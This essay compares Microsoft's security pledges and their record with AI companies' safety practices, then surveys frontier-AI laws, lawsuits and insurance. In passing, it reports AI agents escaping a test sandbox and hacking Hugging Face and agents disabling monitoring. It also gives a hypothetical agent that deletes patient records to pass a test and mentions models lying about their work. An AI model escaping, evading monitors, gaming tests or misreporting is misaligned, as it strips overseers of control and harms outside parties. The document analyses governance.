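| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | Staff time, and delay whenever a leader uses a veto | After July |
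| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Staff time and access to confidential material | After July |
| Anthropic's suspension of internet access in evaluations | Less realistic tests | After Claude had acted on real websites |

Most of the costly safety steps came after harm had occurred. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December 2025 that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, so it had anticipated the danger. It had also promised layered safeguards and an advisory council of security experts. Yet it extended monitoring to all powerful models that use tools only after agents had attacked another company.

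Nuclear operators and airlines also tightened their rules after disasters, so the changes aren't worthless just because they came late. But nuclear and aviation regulators could require every operator to apply the lessons. After July, each AI company decided for itself how much of OpenAI's experience was relevant to it, and Anthropic initially decided that very little of it was.

### Models that stay inside the company

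Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. The report relies on people inside the companies and doesn't establish how many employees hold these views.

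If the report is accurate, both companies are holding back products they could sell, which is what a company that puts safety before release would do. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but neither promised to stop developing the models.

Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from criminals misusing them and give the developer more time to test them. But Anthropic says that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A more powerful model would also have more ways to escape.

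A company that can't sell its best model also has a stronger reason to use it internally. If the model speeds up research, the company can build the next one sooner and recover some of the lost revenue. METR's November report suggests that Anthropic's models already speed up its work a lot.

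## Microsoft's two attempts to put security before features

AI companies' promises to put safety first are at most a few years old, so nobody knows how well they will last. Microsoft promised in 2002 and again in 2024 to rank security above features, which gives a record of almost 25 years.

### The 2002 memo

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft products, and some customers began to reconsider using its web server. Michael Howard, a security engineer at the company, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that his small team couldn't keep up while helping product groups one at a time. That autumn, security bugs turned up in .NET, Microsoft's new programming platform. Howard and his colleagues paused its development, trained all the engineers and looked for more bugs. In December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill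 Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, and gave him a book on the subject.

Gates emailed every employee on 15 January 2002. He wanted computing to become "as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water services and telephony", and called this goal Trustworthy Computing. When staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security." His reasons were largely commercial. New features would be worthless if customers didn't trust the software, and a flaw in one product damaged the reputation of all the others.

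The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full and criticized it. Gates had praised a change to Outlook that stopped email viruses, and the article pointed out that Microsoft had made it only after years of public humiliation. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted this as the company's third security initiative in a year. He still thought it more likely to succeed than the others, partly because it came from the top of the company.

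According to a USENIX slide on the memo, which cites the New York Times, 7,000 Microsoft programmers stopped development for security training in February 2002. A year later, Gates wrote that the halt had involved 8,500 Windows engineers and lasted ten weeks. By his figures, that is about 1,600 person-years of work on something customers couldn't see.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

A halt can remove flaws from existing code, but it does little about the code people write afterwards. Microsoft therefore created the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security tasks for each stage of making a product, and made it mandatory for most of its products in 2004. In outline, it works like this:

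1. Developers learn how common security errors arise.
2. The team sets a "bug bar", which defines the kinds of flaw it must fix before release.
3. Designers draw up a threat model. They trace how data moves through the program and ask at each point how an attacker could read, change or block it.
4. Programmers avoid functions known to be risky, and run tools that scan the code for errors.
5. Testers attack the finished program, for example by feeding it malformed files.
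6. A security adviser reviews all this work and can withhold approval. The team must then fix the problem or ask senior executives to decide.
7. After release, a response team handles any flaws that people report.

The bug bar is clever because a team that sets its standard early will find it awkward to lower that standard in the week before a launch. The final review works only if the executives who hear appeals are willing to uphold it.

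Microsoft's own figures suggest that the process helped. In January 2008 the company's Jeff Jones counted 66 flaws disclosed in Windows Vista's first year, compared with 119 in the first year of Windows XP, which came out before the memo. The comparison depends on how hard people looked for flaws. More researchers were looking by 2007, which makes the drop more impressive, but fewer people used Vista, which made it a less attractive target.

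In August 2003, the Blaster worm exploited a Windows flaw that ten weeks of checking had missed in Windows Server 2003, the first version released after the halt. But Microsoft had built that version with a new compiler setting that detects this type of attack while the program is running. The setting shut down the affected service, so the worm couldn't spread on those machines.

### The key that should have expired

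In 2014 Microsoft broke up its Trustworthy Computing group and moved the work into other divisions. By then it was running much of its software for customers in the cloud, so security depended on daily operations as well as careful programming.

When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and lets the holder in. Anyone who steals the key can sign their own tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board was a US government panel of officials and private experts. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group linked to the Chinese government did this with a stolen key from 2016. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the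 State Department alone.

Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021. Software replaced the keys for business accounts automatically, but staff replaced those for consumer accounts by hand. After a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It hadn't finished the automatic system for them, and nothing alerted staff that a key was getting old.

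Here Microsoft put keeping the service running, which Gates's memo had also made a priority, ahead of security. The second error was closer to the conflict between security and features that Gates had in mind. Customers had asked for a single list of valid keys for consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided one without properly updating the software that checked tokens, so a stolen consumer key could open a business mailbox.

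The State Department noticed the break-in because it had paid for a more expensive licence with detailed logs, and its staff had written their own alert. Customers on cheaper plans couldn't see those logs, so Microsoft was in effect charging extra for the ability to detect this kind of break-in.

The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and concluded that the company had "drifted away" from Gates's priorities. It recommended that managers consider holding back new features until security had improved substantially. Cybersecurity Dive summarised the board as finding that Microsoft's culture put features and speed to market first. The board warned against letting commercial factors undermine security, but the decisions it describes in most detail concern outages and postponed repairs.

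Competition can't be the whole explanation either, because Microsoft's main cloud rivals had safeguards it lacked. Google, for example, had rebuilt its identity system after hackers attacked the company in 2009, and replaced keys automatically where possible. Customers could hardly have rewarded Google for this, since they couldn't see how often either company changed its keys.

### "Do security"

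Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the intrusion but before the board's report. Two months later, it disclosed that Russian intelligence had broken into its corporate email. TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* (2024) explains that the hackers got in through an old test account without multifactor authentication, so a password was enough to log in.

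The board's report came out in April 2024. Within weeks, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that security would come "before all other features and investments". In a memo to staff on 3 May, *Prioritizing security above all else*, Nadella (2024) set much the same rule as Gates had. He wrote that if security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security", and that new features and support for old systems might have to wait.

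Unlike Gates in his memo, Nadella tied part of senior leaders' compensation to meeting security plans. According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*, every employee also got a "Security Core Priority" in the company's review system. For the year to June 2024, Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus to reflect his responsibility for security, and received $5.2 million, about half of what he would otherwise have got. His total pay still rose 63 percent to $79.1 million, mostly in shares.

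Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on this work for 11 months. At an assumed $200,000 per engineer per year, that would cost about $6 billion. Microsoft doesn't explain what counted as security work or how much of it engineers would have done anyway. The company had already given the same figure in September 2024, so we can't tell from it whether the effort grew or shrank over the following winter.

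### What the progress reports measure

The initiative has 28 objectives. In April 2025, Microsoft rated five as nearly complete and 11 as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) again rated five as nearly complete, and 12 as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. If there were still 28 objectives, ten had not yet made significant progress after more than two and a half years.

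The more detailed figures are easier to judge next to the failures they are meant to prevent.

| What went wrong | Microsoft's remedy | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| An old signing key still worked | Keys kept in secure hardware and replaced automatically | In place by September 2024 |
| Business email accepted a consumer key | One shared piece of software to check tokens | 90 percent of tokens for Microsoft's own apps, April 2025 |
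| A test account needed only a password | Login methods that resist phishing | 99.97 percent of user and device pairs, July 2026 |
| One break-in could lead to others | Separate credentials for separate systems; removal of unused apps | 98.7 percent separated and 1.4 million apps removed, July 2026 |
| Microsoft lacked the logs to trace the stolen key | Logs kept for at least two years | No percentage given |

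The July figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), which also reports that 83 percent of the systems that build its software can no longer download components from unapproved sources. The first row matters most because it concerns a task that staff had stopped doing and that no longer depends on them.

High percentages can still leave gaps. If Microsoft had 500,000 pairs of users and devices, 0.03 percent would be 150 pairs, and the Russian hackers needed only one account. The figures also measure work completed, not attacks prevented, so a company can make real progress on its planned security work and still fail its customers elsewhere. In July 2025, for example, hackers broke into SharePoint servers around the world through flaws that Microsoft's first patch had not fully closed.

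Alex Stamos, then head of security at the rival firm SentinelOne, told TechTarget in 2024 that Microsoft had made "laudable organizational changes" but no practical or technical improvements that outsiders could see. He also wanted a full explanation of the Russian break-in. The later figures address part of his complaint, but the review board can't check them because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

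### Recall and the AI code of conduct

The first public test of Nadella's rule came within three weeks, when Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024. This feature for new Windows computers would have been on by default, taking a picture of the screen every few seconds and using AI to make everything on it searchable. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others found that an early version kept the text from these pictures in a database that malicious software on the computer could easily read, so a thief could have copied months of passwords, messages and medical letters at once.

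On 7 June Microsoft made Recall optional and promised stronger encryption. A week later it pulled the feature from the computers' 18 June launch, although Recall was one of their main selling points. The redesigned version keeps its data in a protected area of the machine and asks users to prove who they are before they open it. General release began in April 2025, ten months late.

Microsoft accepted a visible commercial cost, as the memo required. But a threat model should have caught the problem at the design stage, since the first question about a searchable record of somebody's screen is who else could search it. Either the review missed the problem or managers went ahead anyway, and Microsoft applied the rule only after outsiders had made the flaw embarrassing.

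Recall had an ordinary problem with storage and access. Rules for an AI model's behaviour are harder to write, and Microsoft attempted them in September 2026 with a draft code of conduct for its own models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is 37 pages long and should guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to a September article in THE Journal. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than circumvent a rule.

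This would be a good rule for the hospital's coding agent, which should report that it lacks permission rather than use a borrowed password. But Gates and Nadella were telling employees what to do when a deadline conflicted with security. A code for models doesn't cover what a manager should do if a nearly finished model breaks the code once in 1,000 jobs. Microsoft was still asking for comments on the draft and had not used it in training, so there are no results to assess. The code also applies only to Microsoft's own models, while some of its products run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

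### 1,413 fixes in one month

Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 security flaws in its October 2026 monthly update, according to *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026). The company had issued about 7,600 vulnerability notices in the two decades after Gates's memo, so this one update equaled almost a fifth of that total.

The number of reported flaws can be high because the code is bad or because researchers are good at finding flaws. Suppose a product contains 10,000 flaws and researchers find and report 2 percent of them each month, or 200. They would report 1,400 if the product had 70,000 flaws, or if it still had 10,000 and better tools found 14 percent of them. Customers are worse off in the first case and probably better off in the second.

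The timing strongly suggests that better tools explain the increase. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws*, reported that July's total was almost three times June's, which puts June at roughly 200. The count rose about sevenfold in four months. Much of the code in Windows is years old, so a decline in its quality can't explain the rise. Microsoft credits AI for the discoveries. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, considers the surge a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers.

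Still, many of those flaws had survived more than 20 years of promises and reviews, and new code could also be getting worse. To show whether it is, Microsoft could publish when its programmers wrote each piece of faulty code, or run the same tool on old and new versions of a product.

It could also estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 300 flaws and the other finds 200, with 60 in common, the second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws. Its 200 are then probably about a fifth of all the flaws, so the product has around 1,000, of which about 560 are still unknown. The estimate will be too low if both teams rely on the same AI model, because they will tend to find the same flaws.

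Finding a flaw also helps only those customers who install the fix. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) describes the strain on security teams, who often have to test updates before installing them. Between January and mid-October 2026, Microsoft fixed more than 4,000 flaws, while the US government added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of those known to be exploited. One expert advised starting with the 26. That is good advice for a hospital that can't often take its systems offline, but the list will grow because attackers can study each patch to learn what it repairs.

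### What carries over to AI models

Microsoft began both efforts after attackers had caused damage and outsiders had made that damage hard to ignore. In 2001 the pressure came from customers who might leave, and in 2024 it came mainly from the government. OpenAI's changes after July 2026 followed the same pattern, so its attention to security may also fade once the accidents are out of the news.

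The parts of Trustworthy Computing that lasted best were those that people didn't have to keep choosing. The compiler setting protected Windows Server 2003 from a flaw nobody had noticed, and an automatic system kept replacing business keys. People had to replace the consumer keys by hand, which was an unpopular job, and they stopped after one bad outage. Nadella's decision to link pay to security may keep managers interested for longer than a memo would, but it still relies on a yearly judgement by people who also want to sell products.

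AI companies can copy much of this for the systems around a model. They can protect model weights as Microsoft now protects its signing keys, keep logs long enough to investigate a theft, and include those logs in the basic price. They can also give a security reviewer the power to delay a release, as OpenAI's September guidelines do for training runs.

A model's misbehaviour is harder to fix than a flaw in Windows. A Microsoft engineer can find the faulty lines of code, change them and check that the old attack no longer works. If an agent deletes patient records to make a test pass, there are no such lines to change. The developer can train the model further, but this may only make the behaviour rarer, and it may alter something else that used to work. Customers can look up whether a Windows computer has a particular patch, but they have no comparable way to check whether a model has stopped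 lying about its work. A bug bar also can't simply rule out a type of misbehaviour that testers can measure only as a rate.

The closest equivalent to Microsoft's compiler setting is a limit outside the model that works even when nobody has predicted the failure. For the hospital, this could be a login that expires each night unless a staff member renews it.

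## Whether law and liability can make safety pay

Microsoft's 2002 promise could fade partly because breaking it carried no legal penalty. The law makes safety pay when the penalty for neglecting it, multiplied by the chance of having to pay, exceeds what the company gains from the neglect. The company in the earlier invented example came out $70 million ahead by skipping a safety test. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if regulators caught it every time. A $2 billion fine would, if the company thought its chance of having to pay was above 3.5 percent.

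Fines that sound large can be trivial for a frontier developer. According to a securities filing that Fortune described in November, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about $185 million a day.

### Duties to publish a safety framework and follow it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is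 about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

The law lets companies choose their own safeguards, an approach Ziosi describes as "trust but verify". Companies disclose the evidence, government bodies check the claims, and lawmakers use what they learn to write better rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable defence of a first law, but leaving the choice of safeguards to companies also allows them to reduce their legal risk by promising less.

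California nearly enacted a stronger law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation that caused serious harm, or up to $100 million for a $1 billion training run. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill's narrower replacement, SB 53, also lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying.

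New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts similar duties on large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed limits of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down. Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind.

The European Union's penalties are much larger. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign agree to decide in advance which risks they will accept, test their models against those limits and report the results to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act. Since August 2026, the European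 Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company earning $17 billion a quarter, the maximum fine is about $2 billion, enough to change the decision in the invented example. But the Commission has had this power for only a few months, so companies can't yet tell how likely a fine is.

### What OpenAI changed

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a document explaining how it meets both SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI still uses its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, and comparing the two documents gives some idea of what the law added.

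OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers any single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage, which is close to the wording of SB 53, as well as harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its main risk categories in April 2025, but the EU code includes manipulation, so the company had to address it again.

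The law lengthened the list of dangers faster than OpenAI learned to test for them, and the company admits that it can't yet measure them all. It has no risk tiers for manipulation, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". At the top of those tiers, a model could evade human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect.

The document also requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could make that judgement wrong. Every six months it decides whether to update the report on its most capable models, though it can skip the update if it plans to release a better model within a month. OpenAI replaces its models so often that it could use this exception a lot.

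The most important rule is that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. SB 53 makes it unlawful to break such a rule after publishing it. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, which still has one, the new framework has no clause about relaxing safeguards when a rival behaves carelessly. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable by "holistic judgment", and says only that it "may" consult outside experts. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had broken a rule this loose.

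In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its own safety framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could work alone for long periods.

Publishing a framework still gives outsiders something to check. The May framework stated that model execution was "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning in isolated environments with few outside connections. Less than two months later, hundreds of agents escaped one of these environments. The framework did not prevent the escape, but a specific public claim that turns out to be wrong is useful to anyone who sues.

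### Reporting accidents

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The one category that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

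The attack on Hugging Face fell outside this definition. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not think the attack met the reporting threshold. A rule that applies only after injuries will miss most of the warnings that could prevent them. It would be better to require a report whenever an agent enters somebody else's computer without permission, even if it does no damage.

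The EU code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a summary of a Euronews report that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about such attacks. Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies.

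New York will require reports within 72 hours. Such deadlines don't help if a developer doesn't know what its agents did, as seems to have happened with the Australian Medicare portal.

### Who can safely speak up

Employees may know about an accident or a missing safeguard before any regulator does. Under SB 53, large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers and update them every month on the response. If an employee sues over a punishment and shows that speaking up contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

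Few employees qualify for this protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. SB 53 protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law itself. It doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer on a product team who notices that managers have cancelled half the planned tests. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, but testing a model too little is usually legal.

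In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees. Public frameworks should help staff in both places by letting them look up what their company has promised, which the former OpenAI employee could never work out.

### Negligence and strict liability

Unlike fines, which go to the state, liability makes a company pay the people it harmed. This directly reduces the externality that makes skipping safety work profitable.

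Suppose the hospital's agent swaps two patients' allergies and one of them gets the wrong drug. To win a negligence case against the developer, that patient must prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that this caused her injury. Under strict liability, she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the developer was careless.

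Negligence and strict liability both encourage precautions that a court can observe, such as running a standard test, but they treat the remaining risk differently. Suppose a company takes every precaution that a court would expect, and a training run still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $20 billion of harm to other people. Under negligence, the company can ignore that risk. Under strict liability, the risk costs it $20 million on average, so it would cancel a run that it expected to earn less than that. Strict liability therefore also affects how often a company takes on dangerous projects, which suits a technology whose best precautions may not be good enough.

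American law usually doesn't let people recover purely financial losses through either kind of claim, which excludes much of the harm from hacking, such as a week's lost business. Developers can also limit by contract what they owe a customer like the hospital, though the contract doesn't bind an injured patient who never signed it.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over faulty software. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, once the claimant shows that this is likely. Governments can no longer cap the total that a manufacturer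 pays for identical defects.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospital would get nothing for its own losses. A developer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. AI companies often can't predict what a model will do, but they could hardly use this defence when an agent exceeds its instructions, because they have published so many examples of that kind of failure. The directive won't help people with ordinary negligence claims, which were left to national law when the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

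The EU's Cyber Resilience Act works through fines instead of compensation. Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and fix flaws for as long as people can be expected to use the product, normally at least five years. The Act would probably cover an agent that a hospital installs, and the remote computing it depends on, but probably not a chatbot that people only use on a website. Five years of support would be a big change for an industry that replaces its best models within months, though a developer could argue that nobody expects to use its product for that long.

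### What the November lawsuits have to prove

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The state also alleges that OpenAI's public statements that it monitored these tests closely were misleading.

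For the unfair competition claim, the attorney general has to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive people, but not that anyone lost money. The nuisance claim is harder because he has to prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. OpenAI can point out that the July attack hit one company and, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), exposed five customer datasets. The state answers that anyone who uses an internet-connected computer is at risk, since OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

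OpenAI said the lawsuit California filed after the Hugging Face hack appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Courts have not always accepted this kind of defence. In a 1932 negligence case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried working radios, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. OpenAI may have a stronger argument that it is unfair to single it out, although the California Attorney General says in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that the state is monitoring other AI companies too.

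The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 escapes once, the two OpenAI defendants would owe $400,000. But it could count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from unlawful practices and to change how it works under a court order. An order to monitor every test could easily cost more than the fines, because monitoring uses so much computing power.

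| Law | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | How long Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | $3 million per repeat violation | 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | 3 percent of turnover, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |
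| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices for the EU market | 2.5 percent of turnover, or €15 million if higher | 9 days |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Any business in the state | $2,500 per violation | About a second, so the count matters most |

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and they must show that the conduct cost them money or property. The groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's supreme court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits may meet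 this requirement.

The next step is much harder, because the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that developing artificial general intelligence is itself unlawful or unfair, although no statute forbids it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Those warnings show that the companies knew about the danger, but not that a particular model will cause a catastrophe. A judge may well also think that halting a whole industry is a decision for the legislature. California's narrower request to make one company fix specific practices has a better chance.

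Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence and strict liability, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman as a defendant alongside the company. Personal liability could influence an executive who would treat a corporate fine as a business expense. In September, Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Reuters reporting. OpenAI paused training its most capable models after that filing, but a research model had also reached the internet that month, so the lawsuit may have had little to do with the pause.

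### What insurers will cover

In principle, insurance turns the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly bill that managers notice. An insurer can inspect developers before selling them a policy, and charge careful ones less if it expects to pay out less on their claims. Anaesthesia in American hospitals is an encouraging example. From the mid-1980s, doctors studied insurers' malpractice claim files and found that better monitoring of patients' oxygen could have prevented many of the injuries. The profession adopted monitoring standards, and some insurers lowered premiums for doctors who used the equipment.

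AI is harder to insure because insurers have few past claims to learn from, and many have responded by excluding it from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for some of its policies that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use such exclusions yet. A few specialist insurers now sell cover for AI products, typically after testing them.

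The insurance available to AI developers is small compared with the harm their systems could cause. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. If a safety test halved the yearly chance of a claim for the full $300 million from 2 percent to 1 percent, the insurer's expected payout would fall by $3 million a year, and a premium discount of that size would not persuade a developer to run a test costing $100 million.

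Insurers can't just sell bigger policies, because AI failures may not be independent. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance of a $10 million loss each year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and $200 million in reserves will be enough in more than 99 years out of 100. If all the hospitals use the same model and fail together, the average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion to pay the claims in a year when they fail. The nonprofits' complaint cites an amended securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

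Under a US law from 1957, the operator of a large nuclear reactor must buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what happens above that. A similar pool for AI would give developers a financial reason to watch one another's safety. A law would have to require every developer to join, because the most careless company would benefit most from staying out.

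### Whether liability has reduced accidents elsewhere

The best evidence comes from American workplaces. In the early twentieth century, most states replaced negligence claims by injured workers with workers' compensation, which makes employers pay a fixed amount for work injuries regardless of fault. The economist James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery fell after the change. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi later estimated that without workers' compensation, the workplace death rate in the 1980s might have been as much as a third higher. Large employers' premiums depended on their own accident records, so they saved money by preventing injuries.

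Liability worked differently in coal mines than in factories. Price Fishback found in 1987 that fatal accidents in the mines rose when employers became liable for more of them. Miners worked in scattered underground rooms where managers rarely saw them, so employers may have found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to prevent them. Miners who could expect compensation may also have taken more risks. An AI developer's own test environment is more like the factory, because the developer controls everything in it. A hospital using the developer's agent is more like the mine, because the developer can't see whether staff have given the agent too much access.

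Light aircraft provide stronger evidence that making manufacturers pay for all harm can leave users less careful. In 1994 Congress largely ended manufacturers' liability for small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that the chance of an accident then fell by about 14 percent. Owners and pilots retired old planes, flew less at night and took more precautions, apparently because they could no longer expect the manufacturer to compensate them.

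This evidence supports strict liability for accidents during development and testing, where outsiders such as Hugging Face can do little to protect themselves. The developer and the hospital should probably share the cost of accidents at the hospital. We can learn little about catastrophes from either comparison, because the researchers studied accidents common enough to count.

### Concealment, paperwork and small developers

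Liability can discourage the honesty that safety depends on. California's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October report that agents had disabled monitoring and a later paper on how more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another AI company might conclude that the company should investigate less and publish nothing. The state also complains that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents and refused to give investigators full details. This suggests that fear of lawsuits may already be making OpenAI less open, though OpenAI disputes the state's account of its transparency.

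Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but deliberate violations and accidents get no such protection. AI law could similarly set a lower penalty for incidents that developers report promptly and a much higher one for those that investigators have to discover. Victims could still sue for their losses.

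Companies may also put effort into looking careful. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that when American states limited malpractice liability, hospitals spent 5 to 9 percent less on elderly heart patients, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering care to protect themselves from lawsuits. An AI company could similarly produce long risk reports that nobody uses. Regulators can reduce this by testing safeguards themselves instead of asking for documents about them.

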